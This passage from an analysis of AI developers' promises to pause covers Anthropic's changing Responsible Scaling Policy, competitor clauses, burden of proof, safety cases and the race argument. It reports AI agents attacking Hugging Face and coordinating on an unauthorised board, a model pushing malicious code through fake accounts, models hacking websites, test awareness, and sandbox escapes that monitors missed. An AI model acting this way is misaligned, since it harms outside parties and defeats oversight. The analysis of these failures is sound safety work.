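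Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Weighing risks against benefits removes the fixed limit, because a large enough benefit can now justify a serious risk, much as in the German airbag ruling. The company may also argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. Version 2 kept this argument for an exceptional case, but it is now an ordinary way to justify a model. If Anthropic relies on it when the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, it must describe how its rivals compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's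 directors.

### What would still oblige Anthropic to stop

Appendix A of the policy contains two duties to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
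- **Careful competitors.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

The appendix also contains a best-practice duty with a limit on cost. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

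Suppose the model in the worked case is highly capable. If Anthropic is a year ahead of everyone else, it must hold the model back, but perhaps only for that year. If all its close rivals have reduced their risk to 0.1%, it must hold the model back until it has done the same. But if one rival is about to deploy a similar model with a 5% risk, neither duty applies, even if every other rival is careful. Both duties also require good evidence about rivals, so neither applies when Anthropic cannot tell what they are doing. The company concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell.

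The limitation to highly capable models also matters because a model might help novices make biological weapons while doing little to speed up AI research. Anthropic would break its promise if it released that model without ASL-3 protections, but the policy would not oblige it to withhold the model if those protections proved too weak.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, published in April 2026, added that the duties in the appendix do not stop the company from taking other precautions, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases those duties do not cover. Anthropic explained on its updates page that this had always been true and that the new wording only made it clearer. However, any company is free to stop without a policy. A promise to consider stopping creates a duty to deliberate, which a company can fulfill and still go ahead.

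Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to a promise in November 2026, when he wrote that it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition concerns AI in general. It would not require a developer to hold back its newest model, even if the developer knew the model was too dangerous, as long as it believed that somebody would eventually learn to build AI safely. In the same essay, Amodei dismissed a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He also presented Anthropic's pause on general releases that month as voluntary.

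Anthropic has also changed the threshold on which both duties depend. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July Anthropic made the second condition harder to meet. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI gave such help. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could". The company explained that it wanted to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that AI which merely keeps progress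 steady should not count.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article.

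The announcement triggered Anthropic's own plans for this threshold, such as the security research and the monitoring of development work, but did not oblige the company to halt. A duty to delay would arise only if Anthropic also had, or was about to have, a highly capable model and knew enough about its competitors. Under version 2, by contrast, a company that crossed a threshold had to put the required safeguards in place or stop, unless the exception for reckless rivals applied.

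Anthropic has also signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, and neither excuses a company because its rivals are going ahead. Its duty under the Code may therefore be stricter than under the RSP, depending on the acceptance criteria it has given the AI Office. California's SB 53 may add less, because Anthropic deals with that law in a separate compliance document, so a breach of the RSP would not necessarily break a promise the state can enforce.

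### The dispute over the change

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND, for example, considers its highest security level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

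Anthropic had good reason not to promise impossible safeguards, but that is a much weaker reason to drop its promise to pause, because it could always have kept that promise by not training the model. The case for the change therefore also rests on a claim in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy's claim was a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

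Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had advocated the changes, defended them in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. But he granted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it could not later abandon.

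Critics including Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's employees had encouraged this impression. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls almost every Anthropic employee they discussed it with saying that the company might have made only vague promises about not advancing the state of the art, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment and people should hold Anthropic to it. Another commenter in the same discussion questions whether Karnofsky's views have been consistent, since he had earlier written the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

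Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic abandoned, among other things, a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz asks how far the company broke promises and how far it benefited from people's responses to them.

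The text of the old policy supports each side in part. The policy was open to revision, and anyone who read the footnote knew that competition might weaken it. But the footnote was narrower than Karnofsky's summary suggests. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, and put the world at serious risk. In February 2026, Anthropic did not name any such developer. It used its general power to amend the policy because of what it expected to happen.

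The evidence about what employees said is weaker, because it is mainly critics' recollections of private conversations. Employees also cannot change a company's policy by describing it too generously. But Karnofsky's admission makes the recollections more believable, and a company that benefits from a generous reading of its promise has some responsibility to correct that reading.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to avoid unilateral promises. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus for the company's planned share sale as showing that it will not slow down on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators. On this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The argument about careless rivals could still be right, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence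 for it from people who would not profit.

### Other developers' promises

METR has surveyed the published policies of twelve AI companies and distinguishes conditions for halting deployment from conditions for halting development. The table compares the main clauses in six policies and gives the date of each version because companies revise them often.

| Developer | When it must stop | How rivals' conduct affects this |
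|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model lacks strong enough safeguards, and Anthropic either has a clear lead or knows that all close rivals are careful | Both duties depend on it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No deployment of a "high" capability model without sufficient safeguards, and no further development of a "critical" one until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be good enough | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards |
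| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | If available safeguards are not sufficient, the company may put deployment or development on hold | Adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | No release of a "high" risk model, and no further development of a "critical" one, unless Meta can reduce the risk | No explicit clause, but a model is "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
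| Microsoft, February 2025 | Development and deployment pause if Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | No clause |
| xAI, August 2025 | No deployment unless the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | No explicit clause |

Only OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have a definite condition for halting development that does not depend from the outset on what rivals do. Microsoft's promise is the closest to the one made in Seoul and has no exception, though Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient mitigation. Google DeepMind's policy allows it to stop but does not require it to. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research, so it recognises that a model can be dangerous before release.

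OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones. It must also announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI does not know what its rivals are doing, its ordinary requirements stay in force. Anthropic's duties to delay begin only when it has good evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it may go ahead. Because AI companies keep much secret from one another, this difference could matter more than any other in the table.

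Meta's policy contains a less obvious competitor clause. A rival's release of a dangerous model would weaken Meta's promise to stop, even if no one amended the policy. For example, if a rival had already released a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, a new Meta model with the same ability would not be the only one to enable that catastrophe. Meta could then classify its model as less than critical and continue developing it.

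xAI has the most precise limit, but it measures how well the safeguards work and not how much risk remains. A model that answers 4% of restricted requests passes, whether those answers would help someone commit a minor offence or build a weapon. The company has also written that it might temporarily shut down a system in response to an imminent threat, which would be a reaction to danger that had already appeared.

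### What a promise adds, and what withdrawing it does

A promise can create a new duty, as when someone with no obligation to lend a friend a car promises to lend it. If developers have no general duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, a promise to stop could give them one. If they already have that duty, the promise makes it more definite. People can reasonably disagree about whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable, but a company that promises to stay below 0.1% has set its own limit. The promise also gives people who relied on it their own grounds for complaint if the company breaks it.

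A policy that a company can rewrite might not be a promise at all. Under American contract law, a promise is illusory, and courts do not enforce it, if the person making it remains free to do as they please. The old RSP was more binding than that, because Anthropic could change it only with its board's approval and had to publish the changes. Anthropic therefore owed people at least compliance with each version until it openly adopted another. It met that duty in February 2026, when it published the new version on the day it took effect.

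In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectations it has created. If I deliberately assure you that I will do something, knowing that you want this assurance, I must do it unless you release me or I have a special justification. On this view, what people reasonably understood a promise to mean matters as well as its exact wording. If Anthropic's employees regularly described the promise to pause as firm, the people they told were owed more than an announcement that it had changed.

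Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits told them this was why they had chosen Anthropic. He does not mention the promise to pause in this passage, but it had been the most distinctive part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Some employees probably considered it when they chose Anthropic over a competitor, and they cannot easily get back the years they have worked there.

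Scanlon's exception for a special justification could still apply to Anthropic. A person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise to save a drowning child. Anthropic would have a similar reason if pausing would leave the world in more danger, although it should have much better evidence for this than a forecast. Someone who justifiably breaks a promise usually still owes something to those who relied on it, such as an explanation or help. Anthropic might owe a frank account of how dangerous its models are. It has promised to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers.

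Withdrawing a promise can also weaken other companies' promises. Google DeepMind has warned that it may not adopt its own protocols unless others adopt similar ones, so each developer that weakens its policy gives Google a reason to do the same. Such clauses can protect a careful company from being exploited, but if every company relies on them, they may all end up with no duty to stop, even though none wanted that result.

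A company can release itself only from duties that it created. Most of the people whom a frontier model puts at risk have never heard of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If they have a right not to be exposed to a 1% chance of catastrophe, they had it before Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, and Anthropic cannot remove it by amending the policy.

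## When a developer knows that its safeguards are insufficient

In the worked case, everyone agrees that the risk is 1% and the limit is 0.1%, so the developer knows that its safeguards are insufficient. Real developers don't have such an agreed figure. More often, nobody has shown either that the safeguards are sufficient or that they are insufficient. Sometimes people who have studied the same model disagree about whether its risk is above the limit. A duty to refrain that applied only when a developer knew its safeguards were insufficient would therefore seldom require anyone to stop.

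### The burden of proof

Suppose the developer's experts can say only that the risk is between 0.01% and 5%, or from a tenth of the limit to fifty times the limit. This evidence is inconclusive, so whether the developer may release the model depends on the burden of proof. The developer may release it if the rule stops only models proven dangerous, because the risk could be as low as 0.01%. If the rule requires proof of safety, the developer must hold the model back, because the risk could be as high as 5%.

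Using the average as a compromise gives the same answer here as demanding proof of safety. If the true figure is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step of the range, there is a 37% chance that it is below the limit. But the average is about 0.8%, eight times the limit, because the high figures raise it far more than the low ones reduce it.

The same thing happens in a dispute. If one team estimates the risk at 0.01% and another at 5%, a developer that is 98% sure the first team is right still faces an average risk of about 0.11%. This gives critics a lot of power, because someone who alleged a 50% risk could stop the model even with only a 1 in 500 chance of being right. A sensible rule therefore has to base a critic's influence on the reasons they give. German reactor law required authorities to take account of dissenting scientists without giving each of them a veto.

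| State of the evidence | Stop only on proof of danger | Go by the average | Demand proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 1% | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| The risk is between 0.01% and 5% | Go ahead | Stop, if each tenfold step is equally likely | Stop |
| One team says 0.01%, another says 5% | Go ahead | Stop, unless the developer is more than about 98% sure of the lower figure | Stop |
| The risk is 0.05% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |

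The main argument for requiring developers to prove safety is that wrongly releasing a dangerous model may cause an irreversible catastrophe, while wrongly withholding a safe one only delays its benefits. The developer also has the best access to the evidence and is the one that wants to expose other people to the risk. British safety law puts the burden of proof on employers in much the same position.

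The main argument against requiring proof that the risk is below the limit is that developers may be unable to provide it, which would make the rule a ban in effect. Delay can also kill people if the model would have helped find a cure. But proof here means sufficient evidence, not certainty. Developers can probably provide it for weak models, which lack the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, though this gets harder as models become more capable.

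### Safety cases

Engineers usually meet a demand for proof of safety with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Trials alone would not be enough, because a developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and nobody can release a frontier model that many times. The developer has to break the claim that the model is safe enough into smaller claims that it can test.

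Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under regulations made in 1992, a company had to make a safety case for a platform and could not operate it unless HSE had accepted the case.

Anthropic has written similar arguments about its own models, though no regulator has to accept them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first attempt, written as practice for obligations the company expected to face later. It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but "not fully negligible".

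Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to reason or act without leaving visible signs), that dangerous misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as the product of three factors: the chance that it exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

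Multiplying the probabilities gives the right risk only if each one takes account of the others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has hidden goals that would lead it to try to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring misses one attempt in ten. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%, the limit in the worked case. But a model that can hide its goals from every test may also be able to hide its actions from the monitors. If the monitors would miss nearly every attempt by such a model, the risk is close to 1%. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz accepts that the models probably lack them, but rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread undetected misalignment.

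A safety case can also miss a danger. Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Mowshowitz objects that arguments against these eight do not rule out others. Every safety case has this problem to some degree, but it is worse for a new technology because engineers have fewer past accidents to draw on.

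Past success can also make the people who write a safety case complacent. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that those who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Anthropic's report cites experience with its earlier models as one of several reasons to think that the latest ones have no severe hidden misalignment. This evidence is relevant, but it weakens as new models gain abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

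### How well developers can tell

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This moved part of the burden of proof onto the company, which had to explain why the risk was low even though nobody had shown that the model had crossed the threshold. By August its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report. Models were scoring so high that the tests could no longer measure differences in their ability.

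Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment has risen over the same period. In April it rated the overall risk from the model Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thus treated its own ignorance as a reason to raise the rating, as a demand for proof of safety would require.

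The rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating but says the company makes marginal risk decisions on "vibes", with staff collecting a lot of data and then judging whether a slightly better model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions. However, nobody can compare "low" with a limit of 0.1% without knowing what range of probabilities it stands for.

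A rating can also be wrong because a safeguard is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The company revised its rating for these weapons after it found the gap. In another case, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz points out that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

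Those events were the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had at first believed that one or two agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. OpenAI's safeguards had failed to contain its models, and the public did not learn the extent of the failure for weeks.

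In each of these cases, proof that a safeguard had failed came only after the failure, so a rule that required such proof would have stopped the developer too late to prevent it. The harm was small this time, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that more capable agents with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He argues that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. On that view, a developer should treat a rival's failure as a warning about its own systems, because it may be using similar methods.

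### Models that suspect a test

Developers rely on tests to predict how a model will behave in use, but the predictions may fail if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

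This figure makes it hard to tell whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Only about 4 in every 100 runs are left in which the model did not consider the possibility, and those runs may differ in other ways too. The model may have behaved the same way regardless, just as a careful employee may wonder whether a strange email is a security exercise without responding any differently.

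Anthropic looked for signs of the same awareness inside the model. It found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offered little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount good test results.

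Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. But they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models are probably safer in use if training explains it, but may be no safer than Mythos 5 if test awareness does.

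Monitoring a model while it works can partly substitute for testing, but it is also getting harder. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

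### A dispute about one number

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows how a dispute can depend on the burden of proof. The threshold depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it.

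METR, which read the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR team estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as before, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while the company was telling investors only that it might do so imminently.

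A range from 1.3 to 3 would not have required Anthropic to act if it needed proof that progress had doubled. If it had to act unless it could prove that progress had not doubled, its own private estimate meant that it should have treated the threshold as crossed in August. The dispute was about how fast AI was improving. METR agreed that the risk was low, so crossing the threshold did not by itself make the models too dangerous. But a company that has to act on a warning sign can delay by demanding more certainty about it.

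### Amodei's condition for stopping

Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that people can build AI safely, but it would take a great deal of evidence to meet that condition. A dangerous model shows only that one attempt failed, and the next might succeed. Amodei also argues that the risk of disaster depends on developers' choices and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. This is reasonable, but it lets a developer blame every failure on a bad choice and conclude that it should choose better next time. Amodei responded to the Hugging Face incident in roughly this way, citing it as a reason to slow down.

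Some evidence could still count against the belief itself. Researchers might show that no feasible test can distinguish a safe model from one that conceals its goals. Or models might defeat each new safeguard, in small incidents over many years, until there seemed to be no good reason to hope for a better one. A forecast that dangerous abilities will arrive before adequate safeguards would support a delay, but it would not meet the condition because it concerns timing.

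The condition also puts the burden of proof on those who argue for stopping. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but would continue if it was unsure. A stricter promise would let the company continue only while it could show a credible way to make its next model safe enough. Unlike Amodei's promise, this one would apply to a model with a risk between 0.01% and 5%.

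Amodei wrote that "we" would stop, which leaves the judgement to Anthropic. Its leaders have spent years on the project, and much of their wealth depends on it. Even honest people find it hard to conclude that such a project cannot succeed. Moral duties usually depend on what someone is justified in believing, so a company that dismissed strong evidence could breach a duty to stop while still keeping Amodei's promise as worded.

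Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could help. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust did not request a review of the August report, although METR reviewed parts of it. The power to request a review also does not include the power to decide that the company must stop.

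### Outside judges and their limits

A developer that judges its own safeguards profits from finding them sufficient. An outside evaluator has less reason to favour that conclusion, can compare several companies, and may notice assumptions that employees have stopped questioning. METR's work supports the case for outside evaluation, since METR took a less favourable view of the research threshold than Anthropic had given the public.

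Developers can reply that outsiders face the same uncertainty. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Outsiders also make mistakes. AISI (2026) reported that during its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. This did no real-world harm, but AISI, a government institute, had failed to contain a model it was testing for danger.

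This reply is right about what outside judges know, but they can be useful without knowing more than the developer. If the honest estimate of the risk is 0.01% to 5%, a company eager to release may persuade itself that the answer is 0.05%, while a judge with nothing to gain is more likely to report the whole range. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, because an independent judge will approve the model if blocking it requires proof of danger, but not if releasing it requires proof of safety.

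Outside judges can also be biased. People blame an official who approves something disastrous but seldom notice the cures an official delays, so a regulator may be too cautious. An evaluator that depends on companies for access may be too lenient, even if it takes no payment, as was the case with METR in the OpenAI investigation.

Companies have also set limits on the outside reviews so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much greater access for the later assessment of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

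The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not say whether OpenAI's safeguards were now sufficient. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its plans to fix them.

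## The argument that stopping alone gives the lead to less careful developers

A developer can accept that its safeguards are insufficient and still refuse to stop, because it expects the world to be more dangerous if it does. This is the race argument. It rests on a prediction about total risk, and the prediction can be true even if rivals' conduct never justifies one's own. It has four premises:

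- Rivals would reach the same capability anyway, and not much later.
- They would be less careful.
- A careful developer at the front lowers the total risk, either by building the most powerful AI first or by raising other developers' standards.
- A developer that stops alone gives up this influence.

The argument needs all four. For example, rivals that get much of their progress by copying the leader might take years longer to reach the same capability if the leader stopped.

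Many people in the industry feel the pressure this argument relies on. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei writes that Anthropic grew out of the idea that a careful company could make AI less risky than it would be if the company did not exist. Other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published. Its responsible practices would attract talented people, and competitors would have to match those practices to hire them. Its published risk analyses would help the public oversee the industry. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

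This version of the race argument has the practical advantage that the careful company does not have to win. Amodei thinks such a company has more influence if it leads, but still has some if it does not.

Amodei also makes an argument about countries. In September 2026 he wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He had explained his reasoning in a *ChinaTalk* interview about competition with China (Schneider, 2025), where he called it "absolutely correct" that China would overtake the United States if American developers slowed down. His solution was to build a lead through export controls on chips, then use part of that lead to work on safety. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps use six months of that to make its own systems safe. He added that the plan might prove futile.

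### Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has many readers among AI safety researchers, defended a different version in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") in autumn 2026. According to his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA believe that companies that take alignment seriously must stop building more powerful AI, that their employees should resign, and that countries should restrict AI, whatever they expect others to do. Alexander objects that these supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

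Alexander compares two plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C covers everything people might do without one. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises how Plan C is supposed to work:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over those that do not.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves.
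3. They turn all their effort to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

Alexander doesn't prefer this plan. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply in which Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Alexander also accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one. (Buterin and Pace object to Plan C mainly on moral grounds.)

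The case against SURA is that Plan A will probably not happen, so in a large share of the futures that go well, somebody carries out Plan C successfully. If the careful companies stop and their most worried employees resign, careless people will carry it out. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point but disagrees with the conclusion.

### A worked example

Suppose that a careful developer has a 40% chance of being the first to build an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that whoever is first determines what happens. The careful developer's AI would carry a 1% risk, as in the earlier worked case, and a rival's would carry 2%. If the careful developer stays in the race, the total risk is

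0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.6%.

If the careful developer leaves, a rival will be first and the risk of catastrophe will be 2%. Staying therefore reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points, a large benefit if the catastrophe could kill millions of people.

But an extra competitor may also make everyone hurry, which leaves less time for safety work and could easily cancel the benefit of staying. If the careful developer's presence raises everyone's risk by a quarter, its own risk becomes 1.25%, its rivals' becomes 2.5%, and the total is 2%. With any larger increase, leaving is safer. The table shows how this break-even point moves if one assumption changes.

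| Assumption | Risk if it stays | Risk if it leaves | Increase in everyone's risk that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6% | 2% | 25% |
| Rivals copy some of its safeguards, which cuts their risk to 1.5% while it stays | 1.3% | 2% | About 54% |
| It is only slightly more careful than its rivals, with a 1.8% risk | 1.92% | 2% | About 4% |
| It has only a 10% chance of being first | 1.9% | 2% | About 5% |

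All of these figures are based on the assumption that only the first AI matters. That is plausible if the first very powerful AI could prevent anyone from building a dangerous one later. It is much less plausible for misuse, because a terrorist can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, regardless of which came first. If the careful developer and one rival both release a model, with independent risks of 1% and 2%, the total risk is about 3%, compared with 2% if the careful developer leaves. The careful developer's presence would have to halve the risk from its rival's model to keep the total at 2%.

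The same figures illustrate Alexander's worry. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause that would cut the risk to 0.1%, and that without a pause the risk is 1.6%. The overall risk is then 1.3%. If the careful developer stops and the others keep racing, the risk without a global pause rises to 2%. Stopping would then have to raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to about 37% to keep the overall risk at 1.3%.

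Mowshowitz tentatively expects moderate forms of SURA to help even if the world never agrees to a pause, and believes that resigning from an AI company and raising the alarm changes people's minds. But Alexander thinks SURA makes even a global pause less likely.

### What a model of the race implies

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing.

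Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The amount of safety the leader can afford follows in a few steps:

1. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ.
2. Overtaking would be worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, because its AI would be safe with that probability. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s.
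3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s is greater than Δ/e.
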